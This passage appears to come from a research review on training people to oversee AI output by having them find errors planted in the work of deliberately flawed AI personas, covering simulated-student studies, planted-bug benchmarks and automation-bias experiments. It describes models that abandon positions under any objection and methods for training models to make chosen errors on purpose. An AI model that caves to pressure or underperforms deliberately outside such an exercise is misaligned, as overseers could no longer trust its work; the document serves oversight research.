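Chen and colleagues conclude that teaching ChatGPT did little to improve students' error-correction skills. They inferred this from the correctness of the pseudocode, without asking anyone to find a bug, so the evidence is weak either way. Their explanation is plausible, though. They had relied on GPT-4's own mistakes to make it seem like a beginner, but it tended to write correct code. Students who taught it submitted 1.95 solutions on average, compared with 2.90 for those who wrote their own, so they had fewer failures to learn from. The researchers suggest using a weaker model or having the agent make mistakes on purpose. Models have since become better at exercises like this one, which strengthens the case for planting errors.

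AlgoBo is another teachable agent whose designers decide what it knows and what it gets wrong, as far as the underlying model follows their instructions. In a study by Jin (2023), 40 beginners taught it binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part left to search. AlgoBo's code lacked the step that narrows the search. For half the beginners, AlgoBo also asked probing questions, and a separate helper commented on their teaching. In this group's conversations, 8.4% of the messages sent during problem-solving developed new ideas, compared with 3.5% in the other group. However, this group did not rate how well they had understood, explained and questioned any higher than the other group did. The researchers did not measure learning before and after because they assumed that one session would be too short to make much difference.

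In *GPTeach* (Markel, Opferman and colleagues, 2023), teaching assistants and other participants practised how to treat students by holding online office hours with pairs of students simulated by GPT-3, some panicky and others apathetic. Their goals included making the students feel safe and getting them to help each other. When asked how likely they were to recommend the tool they had used, four people who used GPTeach gave it 8.5 out of 10, while six who used a scripted alternative gave that 5.7. These ratings show that people liked GPTeach, but they don't measure whether people taught better afterwards.

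Two faults in GPTeach would matter more in a flawed persona. First, the simulated students generally accepted whatever they were told, however poor the explanation. A reviewer who trained on such a persona could raise a mistaken objection and believe she had caught an error. Second, the simulated students stopped replying 95 times because of technical limitations, and participants often took the silence to mean something. One worried about having been too intimidating. If a flawed persona misbehaves by accident, a trainee may likewise think the misbehaviour is part of the exercise, and the trainer's answer key will not cover it.

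Gee and Bejarano describe a larger programme of this type called GLOW, which a university computer science department used with 266 graduate teaching assistants. The assistants improved as they repeated conversations with the simulated students, and had the most trouble with aggressive ones. The practice was associated with more confidence about difficult cases than a discussion and quiz that took similar effort. That comparison is fairer than GPTeach's, but it also concerns how people feel about handling students. An assistant could get better at calming angry students without getting better at finding bugs in their code.

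### Practice with and without guidance

The best controlled evidence on learning to locate planted bugs comes from a study with no simulated students. Zhang, Roy and Arnaoudova (2025), in *Context-Specific Instruction*, divided 44 computer science undergraduates into four groups of 11. Most of the programs they searched were between 150 and 500 lines long, and each contained one faulty statement that made it give the wrong output without crashing. To score a point, students had to name the exact statement and describe the fault correctly, without editing the code or using search tools.

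In each session, students searched one program for practice, the researchers revealed the bug, and the students then searched a different program as a test. There were four weekly sessions and a fifth after a three-week break. The groups differed only in the guidance they had during practice:

- One group had no guidance.
- One had general advice, such as getting an overview of the code first.
- One had detailed steps that would suit any program, such as finding where the program starts and tracing what it does from there.
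- One had the same steps filled in for the program at hand, with the names of the files, functions and lines to look at.

Nobody had guidance during the tests.

Before any practice, 30 to 40% of the students in each group located the bug. Without guidance, the share was 36% at the start and 38% in the final test, and the changes in between could be due to chance. Students given general advice or all-purpose steps did not reliably do better. With guidance specific to the program, the share rose from 30% to 80% after one practice task and was still 80% after the three-week break. These students also cut their average time from 39 minutes to about 13.

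The groups were so small that one student could change a result by about ten percentage points. After correction for the number of comparisons, the group with specific guidance did significantly better than the group without guidance only in the third session. The difference in the final test, 80% against 38%, was not statistically significant after the correction. But the group with specific guidance did best in every session, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

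The result matters for flawed personas because the group without guidance received the simplest version of the proposed training, in which they looked for a planted error and were then told where it was. Over five sessions, this did not make them reliably better at finding the next one. A trainer probably also has to show how a person could have found that particular error. For the missing age filter at the online shop, that means pointing to the suspicious customer count rather than just advising people to check the filters. However, Zhang and colleagues gave their guidance while students were still searching, so it may not work as well if it comes only afterwards.

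Zhang and colleagues' study also helps explain the HypoCompass results. HypoCompass's hints, explanations and confused replies all concern the particular program, which might be why a single session seemed to help. The students' faster second test is weaker evidence of learning, because familiarity could easily have saved them some time. Zhang and colleagues' students without guidance also got much faster, from around 40 minutes to 23 by the fourth session, without becoming reliably more accurate.

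Zhang and colleagues told students that every program contained exactly one bug, so their task was more like finding the cause of a customer's complaint than reviewing code that might have no bugs.

### Planted bugs alongside natural ones

In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) planted errors on a much larger scale, in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. The 917 participants wrote instructions for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and ran the code it produced against hidden tests. If the code failed, they saw it unchanged. If it passed, the platform had the same model make several buggy versions and showed students the first that ran but failed a test. One such bug made a program count every negative number twice. The researchers warned students that the model was likely to make mistakes, but the platform did not show which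 bugs were deliberate.

Students dealt with planted bugs much more easily than natural ones. When the first code they received had a planted bug, their next attempt succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 51% for a natural bug. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers counted successes. They planted bugs only in code that the model had got right, so a student who asked it to try again would usually get correct code. This counted as a success even if the platform then planted another bug. Among students who repaired the code by hand, the gap was smaller but still large, at 92% against 63%. Repairs to planted bugs were also smaller, with a median edit distance (roughly, the number of characters changed) of 4, compared with 24 for natural bugs.

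The comparison suggests that altering a line of correct code tends to produce easy exercises. It does not show that a model's own mistakes are harder to repair than planted ones, since many of the natural bugs arose because the student had described the task badly. A trainer who wanted harder exercises could have the persona misunderstand the request and write sensible code for the wrong task.

In their comments afterwards, students often said the exercise had helped them understand code and debug. About half agreed that the bugs were easy to find and fix. But Pădurean and colleagues did not test debugging before and after, and no class did the exercises without planted bugs. They suggest a trial that would include both the tests and a comparison class, and would also test students on new tasks. A similar trial for reviewers would also have to remove the hidden tests, because a failed test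 told these students that the code was wrong before they read it.

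## Can a language model play a convincingly flawed character?

A flawed persona has to make the errors the trainer chose, get everything else right, and stick to its errors until the trainee finds them. The strongest models can give a chosen wrong answer to a short question if the prompt spells out the mistake. Keeping a model wrong through a conversation is harder, because models playing a learner usually switch to the right answer as soon as anyone objects. For training reviewers, it is therefore safer to put the error into the work beforehand, check it, and use the model only to present and discuss the work.

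### Why capable models make poor beginners

The simplest way to create a flawed persona is a role prompt, such as an instruction to answer as a weak student would, but the model can still work out the right answer. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this the competence paradox. The model cannot unlearn a rule that a beginner has never learned, so it tends either to solve the problem anyway or to make a superficial slip with no consistent misunderstanding behind it.

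In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model fails to make mistakes when it plays a pupil who makes them. They gave a model real maths tutoring conversations and asked it to write the pupil's next turn. They tried four kinds of role-playing, some of which included a profile of the pupil or limits on what the pupil knew. On turns where the real pupil had made an error, the role-played pupil made no error 82 to 93% of the time. In a separate test with a Brazilian science exam, the weakest third of students got 22% of the questions right, while role-played versions of them got 78 to 83%.

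Yuan and colleagues set three conditions for a valid simulated student. It should make its error wherever the misconception applies. Its explanations should fit what it is supposed to know throughout the conversation. On everything else, it should perform at its assumed level. A flawed persona doesn't need to resemble any real student, but it must meet the last condition. If it makes extra errors in answers that the trainer has marked as sound, a trainee who catches one will seem to have raised a false alarm.

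### What happens when the trainee objects

Suppose a pupil subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and so calculates that 82 − 25 is 63. If his teacher says only that 63 is wrong, he has little reason to suspect his method, but if she explains that he needs to borrow from the tens, he may see the mistake and get 57. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) uses this difference to test simulated students.

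They gave each model a maths problem and a wrong answer, and told it to respond as a student who believed the answer was correct. The model then received one of three kinds of feedback:

- Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the wrong answer.
- Misaligned feedback addressed a different misconception about the same topic. For 82 − 25, it might explain how to line up the columns.
- Generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong and asked the student to try again.

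A faithful simulated student should correct its answer after targeted feedback but not after the other two. Do and colleagues therefore took the share of replies that switched to the right answer after targeted feedback (F_T) and subtracted the average of the shares after misaligned feedback (F_M) and generic feedback (F_G):

Selective Flip Score = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

A score of 1 means that the model always corrects itself after targeted feedback and never otherwise. A score of 0 means that targeted feedback works no better than the other kinds do on average. These are the results for four of the seven models on arithmetic problems:

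| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

No model scored above 0.14 on either of the two problem sets, even when the prompt told it to consider whether the feedback related to its approach. The models that were best at solving the problems were generally the least selective. Having the model explain its wrong answer first didn't help. The stronger models gave explanations that fitted the misconception well, but dropped the misconception when they received feedback. In one case, a model received feedback about a different mistake and replied that it had forgotten that an absolute value can't be negative, a point made only in the targeted feedback.

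The test was harsh in one respect, because the prompt gave the model a wrong answer but not the misconception behind it. It also didn't compare the models with real pupils, some of whom would find their own mistake if asked to try again. Still, most of the models corrected themselves more than 90% of the time whatever the feedback said, which suggests they were simply solving the problem again.

Do and colleagues then trained two of the smaller models to keep making their mistakes until they received targeted feedback. They first fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on example replies in which the student corrected its answer after targeted feedback but defended it, kept it or expressed confusion after the other kinds. Qwen3 4B's score rose by 0.56 on the arithmetic problems and by 0.25 on a set of multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1 8B's rose by 0.45 and 0.09. They next used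 reinforcement learning to reward corrections after targeted feedback and penalise them after the other kinds. This raised the scores further, although in one of the four cases the model also corrected itself more often after misaligned feedback. Models trained on one problem set also improved on the other.

A trainee overseer will question the persona. If asking "Are you sure?" is enough to make it correct its error, she can pass the exercise without finding what was wrong. The persona should hold its position until she identifies the error.

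Stating the misconception in the prompt doesn't always keep the model in character. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied 130 conversations in which teachers practised on simulated primary-school pupils. Each pupil had a written profile of what it knew and misunderstood, and the researchers chose conversations in which the model had departed from the profile at least once. In a subtraction exercise, 67% of departures showed knowledge or methods the pupil should not have had.

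They then recreated moments when the simulated pupil had been too competent. When GPT-5.3-chat, the model behind the original subtraction conversations, saw only the teacher's last question, it departed from the profile again in 62% of the subtraction cases. When it also saw the earlier conversation, the rate was 70 to 90%. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary conversations, because the researchers picked moments when this model had already failed. More capable models generally did better, but setting GPT-5.5 to reason at length made it slightly worse in conversation.

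### Spelling out the mistake

Frontier models do much better when they only have to answer one question. For *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin and Bauer (2026) took 30 misconceptions about Python from a public catalogue and used Claude Fable 5 to write a multiple-choice question and a true-or-false question about each. In one question, a program checks whether a list has any items *and* whether its first item is 1. If the list is empty, Python stops after the first check, and the program prints "safe". Some beginners think Python always makes both checks, so they expect an error.

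Thirteen models answered the 60 questions as if they had the misconception stated in the prompt. These are six of the results:

| Model | Answer that fits the misconception | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 15% |
| Qwen3 30B | 87% | 12% |
| Qwen3-coder 30B | 45% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 55% |

Qwen3-coder, a programming version of Qwen3, began by reasoning from the misconception but then switched to solving the problem. Yeltekin and Bauer attribute this to its training on large amounts of correct code. That explanation doesn't fit every model, since the programming version of Qwen2.5 7B followed the misconception more often than the general version (53% against 38%). Size doesn't fully explain the results either, since OLMo 3, another 7B model, followed it 77% of the time.

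The test was easier than playing a character. Half of the questions were true-or-false, so a model could pass those by working out the right answer and giving the opposite, and nobody challenged its answers. The results are therefore compatible with those of Do and colleagues, who tested no frontier models. A strong model can make a chosen error on request but may not maintain the error under questioning.

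Another option is to plan the error before the model replies. Jiang and colleagues ask the model to predict, in the third person, where a particular pupil will go wrong. Software turns the prediction into rules for the reply, then has the model try again if the reply breaks them. One problem was to find the average speed of a walk out at 10 metres a minute and back at 15. The model predicted that the pupil would average the two speeds and get 12.5, when the right answer is 12. The real pupil got this problem wrong, while all three role-played versions of the pupil got it right.

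In two sets of tutoring conversations, this method reproduced 32% and 57% of real errors. Matches were judged by the kind of knowledge involved, where the error occurred in the solution, and what caused it. A trainer who has already chosen the error can skip the prediction but would still want the rules and the check.

The trainer could model the errors on real ones that reviewers have missed in the past. Moribe and Ushiama (2025) use a similar method in *Imitating Mistakes in a Learning Companion AI Agent for Online Peer Learning*. They correct a learner's essay, list the changes and use the list to generate similar mistakes in a new essay, because the errors a model makes when simply asked for an essay with grammatical errors may not match those of any particular learner.

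### Training a model on wrong reasoning

Fine-tuning can make a flaw more consistent, but it may also make the model worse at problems the flaw shouldn't affect. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on algebra solutions that contained a misconception, such as expanding 3(x + 4) to 3x + 4. The models learned the misconception but also got worse at problems where it didn't apply. Adding correct solutions to the training data largely fixed this, even with only one for every four flawed ones.

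The models needed training data that included the flawed steps. When the data contained only wrong final answers, they reproduced the misconception less than 30% of the time, even after 1,600 examples. A program can generate thousands of step-by-step algebra solutions, but nobody has a similar supply of flawed research reports.

To verify a persona made this way, the trainer would need to test it on new problems, including some where the flaw shouldn't appear. The method seems best suited to training model auditors, because they look for habits a model acquired in training. To train reviewers, it is usually simpler to plant an error in a finished piece of work.

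### Putting the error into the work beforehand

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains the best examples of planted errors in difficult material. It provides five collections of sound and flawed work for testing methods of overseeing AI, though not for training people.

For one collection, researchers took expert solutions to university-level problems, mostly in maths and science, and split them into numbered steps. GPT-4 then put an error into each solution and recorded where it was. The researchers checked every solution by hand and kept 95 of the 187 problems. They rejected some because the original solution contained mistakes or too little detail to verify, and others because GPT-4 had failed to introduce a reasonable error. Four of the flawed solutions still reached the right answer.

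Harder material required more expert work. For graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GPT-4 drafted arguments for a wrong answer, and 20 experts, 17 of them with PhDs, reviewed the drafts. Recchia and colleagues asked for errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with time to search the internet. They also wanted a clear first error, so that other experts would agree on where the argument went wrong. The experts revised 165 of the 198 drafts. For 19 questions, the team changed the answer choices, most often because the experts couldn't otherwise write a convincing wrong argument.

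It is hard to predict how easily people will spot an error, and one that a model misses can still be easy for people to find. For a third collection, GPT-4 planted subtle bugs in Python programs, and the researchers kept 325 that GPT-4 then failed to detect. Human programmers flagged 98% of the flawed programs and only 1% of the sound ones. They had to support each "incorrect" verdict with a test that the program would fail, which may have made them unusually thorough.

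Doctors did much worse on GPT-4's natural errors on medical exam questions. A clinician flagged 44% of its flawed answers and 8% of its sound ones, and gave the same reason as the reference clinician only about a third of the time. The answer key was also less certain, since neither of the two clinicians who checked GPT-4's work chose the official answer for 97 of the 319 questions. Recchia and colleagues left those questions out of their analysis. Planting errors avoids much of this uncertainty, because the trainer starts from work that experts have already approved.

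A planted error still needs checking even if the work fails a test, because the work may be sound. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) collected 120 pairs of sound and flawed hardware designs to test AI reviewers. Six of the "flawed" designs worked correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. These six accounted for half of the bugs the reviewers appeared to miss. A trainer who used such examples would teach people to reject sound work.

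The main differences between the methods are:

| Method | What determines the error | How to control its difficulty | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompt | Mostly the model | Little control | Check every reply |
| Stated misconception | The description in the prompt | Choose tasks where the misconception has more or less obvious effects | Compare the reply with the one the misconception predicts |
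| Fine-tuning on wrong reasoning | The flawed steps in the training data | Choose the flaw and the tasks | Test on new problems where the flaw should and shouldn't appear |
| Error edited in by a model | The editing instructions | Generate many errors and select among them | Run tests and have a person review the result |
| Error written by an expert | The expert | Ask for errors that would fool a particular audience | Have a second expert find the error independently |

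### One task with three flaws

Suppose the persona has to write a Python function that calculates a shop's average daily sales over the first seven days of the month. Days when the shop was closed appear as `None` and don't count, but days when it opened and sold nothing do. The shop always opens at least once in those seven days. A sound version is:

```python
def weekly_average(sales):
    week = [s for s in sales[0:7] if s is not None]
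    return sum(week) / len(week)
```

In one week, the shop's sales were 100, 120, closed, 80, 0, 110 and 190. Sales on the six open days add up to 600, so the average is 100. Each of these flaws changes the code slightly:

| Flaw | Change to the code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crude | `return sum(week)` | 600 |
| Rule-based | `sales[0:6]` instead of `sales[0:7]` | 82 |
| Subtle | `if s` instead of `if s is not None` | 120 |

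With the crude flaw, the code returns the total instead of the average. The trainee can catch it without reading the code, because the average can't be 600 when the best day's sales were 190.

The rule-based flaw comes from the misconception that Python includes the last position in a range. Python numbers the days from 0, so the persona can explain that days 0 to 6 make seven days. That sounds right, but `sales[0:6]` stops before day 6, the last day of the week. The trainee could discover this by trying a week in which only the seventh day had sales. If she also works out the misconception, she can predict that the persona's monthly report will leave out the last day of the month.

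The subtle flaw is harder to find because the code gives the right answer for any week when the shop made sales on every day it opened. In Python, `if s` removes zeros as well as missing values. The trainee has to notice that the request treats closed days differently from days without sales, then test a week that includes an open day with no sales. If the trainer's own tests don't include such a week, they will pass this version as correct, and a filter like HypoCompass's would discard it.

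The trainer can also prepare the persona's replies. If the trainee asks whether the persona is sure, it defends its code. If she asks about the wrong line, it explains that line correctly. It admits the error only when she describes the day without sales or shows a test that fails because of the error.

The labels "crude" and "subtle" are only guesses about difficulty until people have tried the exercise. The trainer should test each flaw on some untrained reviewers and grade its difficulty by how many of them find it. In the EduPanel study, experts caught larger scoring errors more often, but most errors in code or reports have no obvious measure of size.

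### Do simulated errors resemble real ones?

Simulated errors can look more realistic than real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues showed two annotators a mixture of flawed programs written by students and by Claude Sonnet 4. The annotators attributed 84% of the model's programs to students, and on average rated its errors as more plausible than the students' (4.27 against 3.78 out of 5). The study doesn't report how often they correctly identified the students' programs, so the annotators may have been inclined to attribute every program to a student.

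The model's errors were also less varied. About 68% involved faulty conditions or boundaries, compared with 37% of the students' errors. Only 7% of the model's errors fitted none of the named categories, compared with 28% of the students'. Some of the students' errors didn't fit because the program had several things wrong with it. Part of the difference came from the instructions, which asked the model for exactly one error per program. A persona that followed the same instructions could teach reviewers to stop looking after finding one error.

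Language models share some errors with people. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) gave 3,202 multiple-choice questions to models with up to 72 billion parameters. When a model chose a wrong answer, it chose the one most popular with students 49 to 59% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. That share fell to about 39 to 44% when the models assessed each answer separately. A persona based entirely on human misconceptions would therefore leave out many of the model errors that overseers have to catch.

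Small edits to correct work don't reproduce those errors well either. Mahmud compared planted and natural errors in the same 42 hardware designs. Twelve AI reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural errors but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud suggests that a planted error often changes one visible symbol, whereas a model's own error sits in code written to look right. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), another test of AI code reviewers, reports a much larger gap. The reviewers scored 0.847 on small planted bugs and 0.066 on real code changes, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. Human reviewers may respond differently, but the students in Pădurean and colleagues' course also found planted bugs easier to deal with.

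A trainer can get closer to natural errors by asking a model to rewrite working code from scratch and keeping the versions that fail. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) reports that people preferred the bugs produced this way to those a model inserted on request, though even the best setup produced usable bugs only 72% of the time. The trainer doesn't choose the error in advance, but can use the original code and its tests to find where the new version went wrong.

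## Does meeting failures in training make operators check automated advice?

The experiments closest to training with a flawed persona come from process control, where operators monitor an automated plant and step in when something goes wrong. Researchers made an automated aid fail during training, then recorded how closely trainees checked it afterwards. The trainees checked more, but only the part of the aid that had failed.

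Psychologists call it complacency when people check an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Automation bias is the related habit of letting a machine's advice replace one's own look at the evidence. It can lead to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automated aid didn't report it, and commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation. Suppose a programmer uses an AI tool that lists the bugs in a piece of code. She makes an omission error if she misses a bug because it isn't on the list, and a commission error if she "repairs" sound code because the tool listed a bug that doesn't exist.

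### The simulated spacecraft

Most of this evidence comes from one laboratory at the Berlin Institute of Technology, where engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. Automatic controls keep oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and temperature within set limits. When a valve leaks or jams, or a sensor breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm, names the fault and lists the steps for dealing with it. The operator orders a repair, which takes a minute and works only if the diagnosis was right.

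The operator can check all of this herself. Tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the past few minutes stay hidden until she clicks on them, and each appears for ten seconds, so the software records everything she looks at. She also has two small side tasks, writing down a reading every minute and clicking on a symbol that appears at random, so checking the aid takes time away from other work.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used these records to measure two kinds of complacency. For the alarm, they counted how often students clicked on readings during the two minutes before each fault, when everything seemed fine. For the diagnoses, they listed the readings needed to verify each one and calculated the share that the student had looked at. The second measure treats every skipped reading as complacency. That is stricter than the usual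 definition, since skipping some checks can be sensible when an aid is nearly always right.

### Being warned and being let down

Bahner and colleagues recruited 24 students and excluded one who had not followed the instructions. On the first day, the students spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. On the second, they spent an hour learning to use the aid, practising on ten faults. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten faults. These students kept a record of every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how well they had done. Their training was close to what is planned with a flawed persona.

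A 100-minute test with 14 faults came next. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more, missed the thirteenth and gave a false diagnosis for the last.

| | Warned only | Warned, and met two missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per minute when all seemed well | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
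| Share of relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The percentages for the first missed alarm correspond to 8 students out of 10 and 2 out of 11. The groups are tiny, but chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Experiencing failures clearly had an effect beyond that of the warning. Every group received the warning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the warning itself helped.

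It is less clear what students gained from meeting missed alarms in training. Those who had met them looked at the readings more often, which may have made them more likely to see a fault that the aid had not reported. But the students who caught the first missed alarm had not been checking measurably more than those who did not notice it, although with so few people a real link could easily go undetected. It is also possible that the trained students had become better at recognising an unannounced fault, having practised on two and received feedback afterwards. The first explanation calls for exercises that get people to look at the readings, and the second for exercises in understanding what they see.

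A larger experiment in the same laboratory found the same advantage from experiencing false diagnoses. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave 88 students a version of the aid that carried out the whole repair as soon as they confirmed its diagnosis. Again, everyone heard that the aid was not perfect and practised with it while it worked correctly. In the next session, half the students received a false diagnosis for the first fault. Every student then worked through either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the aid gave a final, false one. The table shows how many accepted that last diagnosis.

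| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| **No earlier false diagnosis** | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| **One earlier false diagnosis** | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

A single earlier failure cut commission errors from 20% to 5%. That is a difference of only seven people, but it is consistent with the smaller experiment, in which experiencing a failure did more than a warning alone. Manzey and colleagues had expected a long run of good advice to make students more careless, but found no significant effect. Both students who made the error despite having met a failure did so after the longer run. This might mean that the effect of the failure was wearing off, but two people are too few to tell.

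A far smaller share of untrained students followed a false diagnosis here than in the 2008 experiment. One reason may be that these students were better prepared. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier account of the same experiment, reports that they had to pass a 45-minute test of diagnosing faults by hand before they could take part. Bahner and colleagues mention no such test. If preparation is the reason, knowing the job well protects people from bad advice at least as much as having met a failure does, which fits the results for advanced programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study.

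### The effect stays with the function that failed

The students who experienced missed alarms in training checked diagnoses in the test no more thoroughly than the others did, and they were just as likely to order the wrong repair when a diagnosis was false.

An earlier experiment by the same group, in which trainees met false diagnoses instead of missed alarms, found the reverse. Bahner and colleagues report that these trainees later cross-checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only heard a warning. But they did no more checking when the aid reported nothing wrong, which is when a missed alarm would matter. Each kind of failure taught trainees to doubt the function that had failed but keep trusting the other.

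A group of 23 students is too small to rule out a modest spillover from one function to the other. The comparison of commission errors is also weakened because the warned-only students had met two missed alarms in the test before the false diagnosis came, so both groups had experienced that failure by then. The checking figures allow a cleaner comparison because they come from the first nine faults, before the aid had failed the warned-only group, and they also show no difference. The result is persuasive because two experiments with opposite kinds of failure each found an effect on one function and none on the other. However, Muir and Moray reported in 1996 that distrust did spread between separate functions of a system, and Bahner and colleagues acknowledge the conflict.

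The students' behaviour was reasonable. In training, the aid had missed two of ten faults and correctly diagnosed the other eight, so they had good reason to doubt its alarm and no reason to doubt its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues regard this ability to distinguish between the aid's functions as desirable. But the accuracy of the students' picture of the aid depended on which failures they had met, so the researchers advise trainers to include failures of every automated function.

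This advice is harder to follow for a language model. The Berlin aid had two easily distinguished functions, an alarm and a written diagnosis. A chatbot presents its calculations, sources and reasoning in the same fluent prose, and nobody knows which of these a reviewer would treat as separate functions. A reviewer who has practised on misreported figures might become wary of everything the model writes, or she might recheck every figure and still accept an analysis that silently leaves out an age filter. The Berlin results would predict the second outcome if reviewers treat arithmetic and filtering as different functions. That outcome would be easy to overlook, because a test containing only misreported figures would show a large improvement.

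The difference between omission and commission errors matters here too. Most of the planted errors in the studies so far are wrong statements or wrong lines of code, which a reviewer can see as she reads. If an AI leaves the one dangerous clause out of its summary of a long contract, she can't discover that by reading the summary alone. The trainees who had seen false diagnoses were good at doubting what the aid told them, but no better than anyone else at looking for problems it hadn't reported.

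### What a real failure teaches

In the 2008 experiment, four in five of the warned-only students failed to notice the first missed alarm, but only about one in five failed to notice the second, almost the same rate as students who had met such failures in training. Everyone met the faults in the same order, so the second may have been easier to spot, but that probably doesn't explain much of the change, because the trained students did equally well on both. The warned-only students seem to have learned about as much from one real failure as the trained students had from two staged ones.

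One reason to do the training anyway is that operators can then meet their first failure in a simulator. The students who didn't notice the missed alarm let the cabin atmosphere drift outside its limits, which would be more dangerous in a spacecraft.

The other reason is that the simulator makes failures obvious. If the operator overlooks a fault, the readings eventually go out of range, and if she orders the wrong repair, the problem persists. Reviewers of AI output rarely get such clear signals. Someone who approves a report with a missing filter may hear about it months later or never, and meanwhile she will think the model was right again. With planted errors, trainers know where the errors are and can show reviewers what they missed, which may be the biggest advantage over learning on the job.

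These experiments don't show how long the lesson lasts in a real job. Manzey and colleagues followed some of their students for four half-hour blocks. Those who had met a false diagnosis at the start later looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to verify each correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap did not shrink during the session. But the session lasted only two hours, and the researchers point out that such effects develop over months and years in real workplaces. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, by contrast, programmers' alertness after a visible failure seemed to fade as soon as they met a correct task.

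### Trusting less and checking more

Manzey and colleagues also asked the students how much they trusted the aid. Trust fell sharply after the first false diagnosis and took about 20 correct diagnoses to return to its starting level. The students did not check the aid any less as their trust recovered, which is what a trainer would hope for.

Because trust and checking can change independently, a study that measures only one gives little evidence about the other. This limits what we can learn from the best recent experiment on AI errors and reliance, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026). In it, 577 American adults saw an AI tool attempt to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were on the simplest diagrams for some people and the most complex for others.

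The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents each time it succeeded. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, the best bid is the amount the participant expects to earn from using the tool. Someone who expects it to succeed nine times in ten should bid 45 cents, and someone who expects it to succeed half the time should bid 25 cents.

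People who had seen one error in ten bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24, and those who had seen five bid 21. If people expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they saw, going from one error to five should have lowered the bid by 20 cents, but it lowered it by only 6. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams and may have doubted themselves as much as the tool.

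Anthis and colleagues had predicted that failures on simple diagrams would lower bids more, because a tool that fails at easy things seems unpredictable. The average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In an exploratory analysis, however, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid significantly less after seeing five failures on easy diagrams than after seeing five on hard ones.

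This suggests that how many errors a flawed persona makes may affect trainees' general opinion of AI more than which errors it makes. But the participants never had to find an error, because the researchers showed them the intended diagram and told them afterwards how often the tool had failed. They only had to decide whether to use the tool. An overseer doesn't have that choice, because her job is to check the AI's work, and training that merely lowered her opinion of AI would not help her do it.

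### Looking without seeing

In the Berlin experiments, many people who followed a false diagnosis had checked it, so training people to check may not be enough. In the 2008 experiment, about a fifth of those who followed one had looked at every reading needed to prove the aid wrong.

Manzey and colleagues found a larger share in another experiment, with 56 students. Three groups of 14 worked with different versions of the aid, and a fourth group diagnosed every fault by hand. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a false one, and 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted it. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault was well within the students' abilities and the aid had misled those who accepted its diagnosis. Eleven of those 18 had looked at all the necessary readings first.

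The records show that students who caught the false diagnosis spent more time on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because the numbers didn't fit and they stopped to think. Students who accepted it spent no longer than usual, which may help explain why they missed the error.

In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the final decision and asked people what they had seen. Of the eleven who had accepted the false diagnosis:

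- Six had not looked at all the necessary readings.
- Four had looked at all of them but could not correctly report what they showed. Three of these said that the flow of nitrogen was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was actually much lower.
- One knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

By contrast, only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the false diagnosis had trouble recalling the readings. Manzey and colleagues call the second pattern "looking-but-not-seeing", in which people keep checking after they have stopped paying attention to the results.

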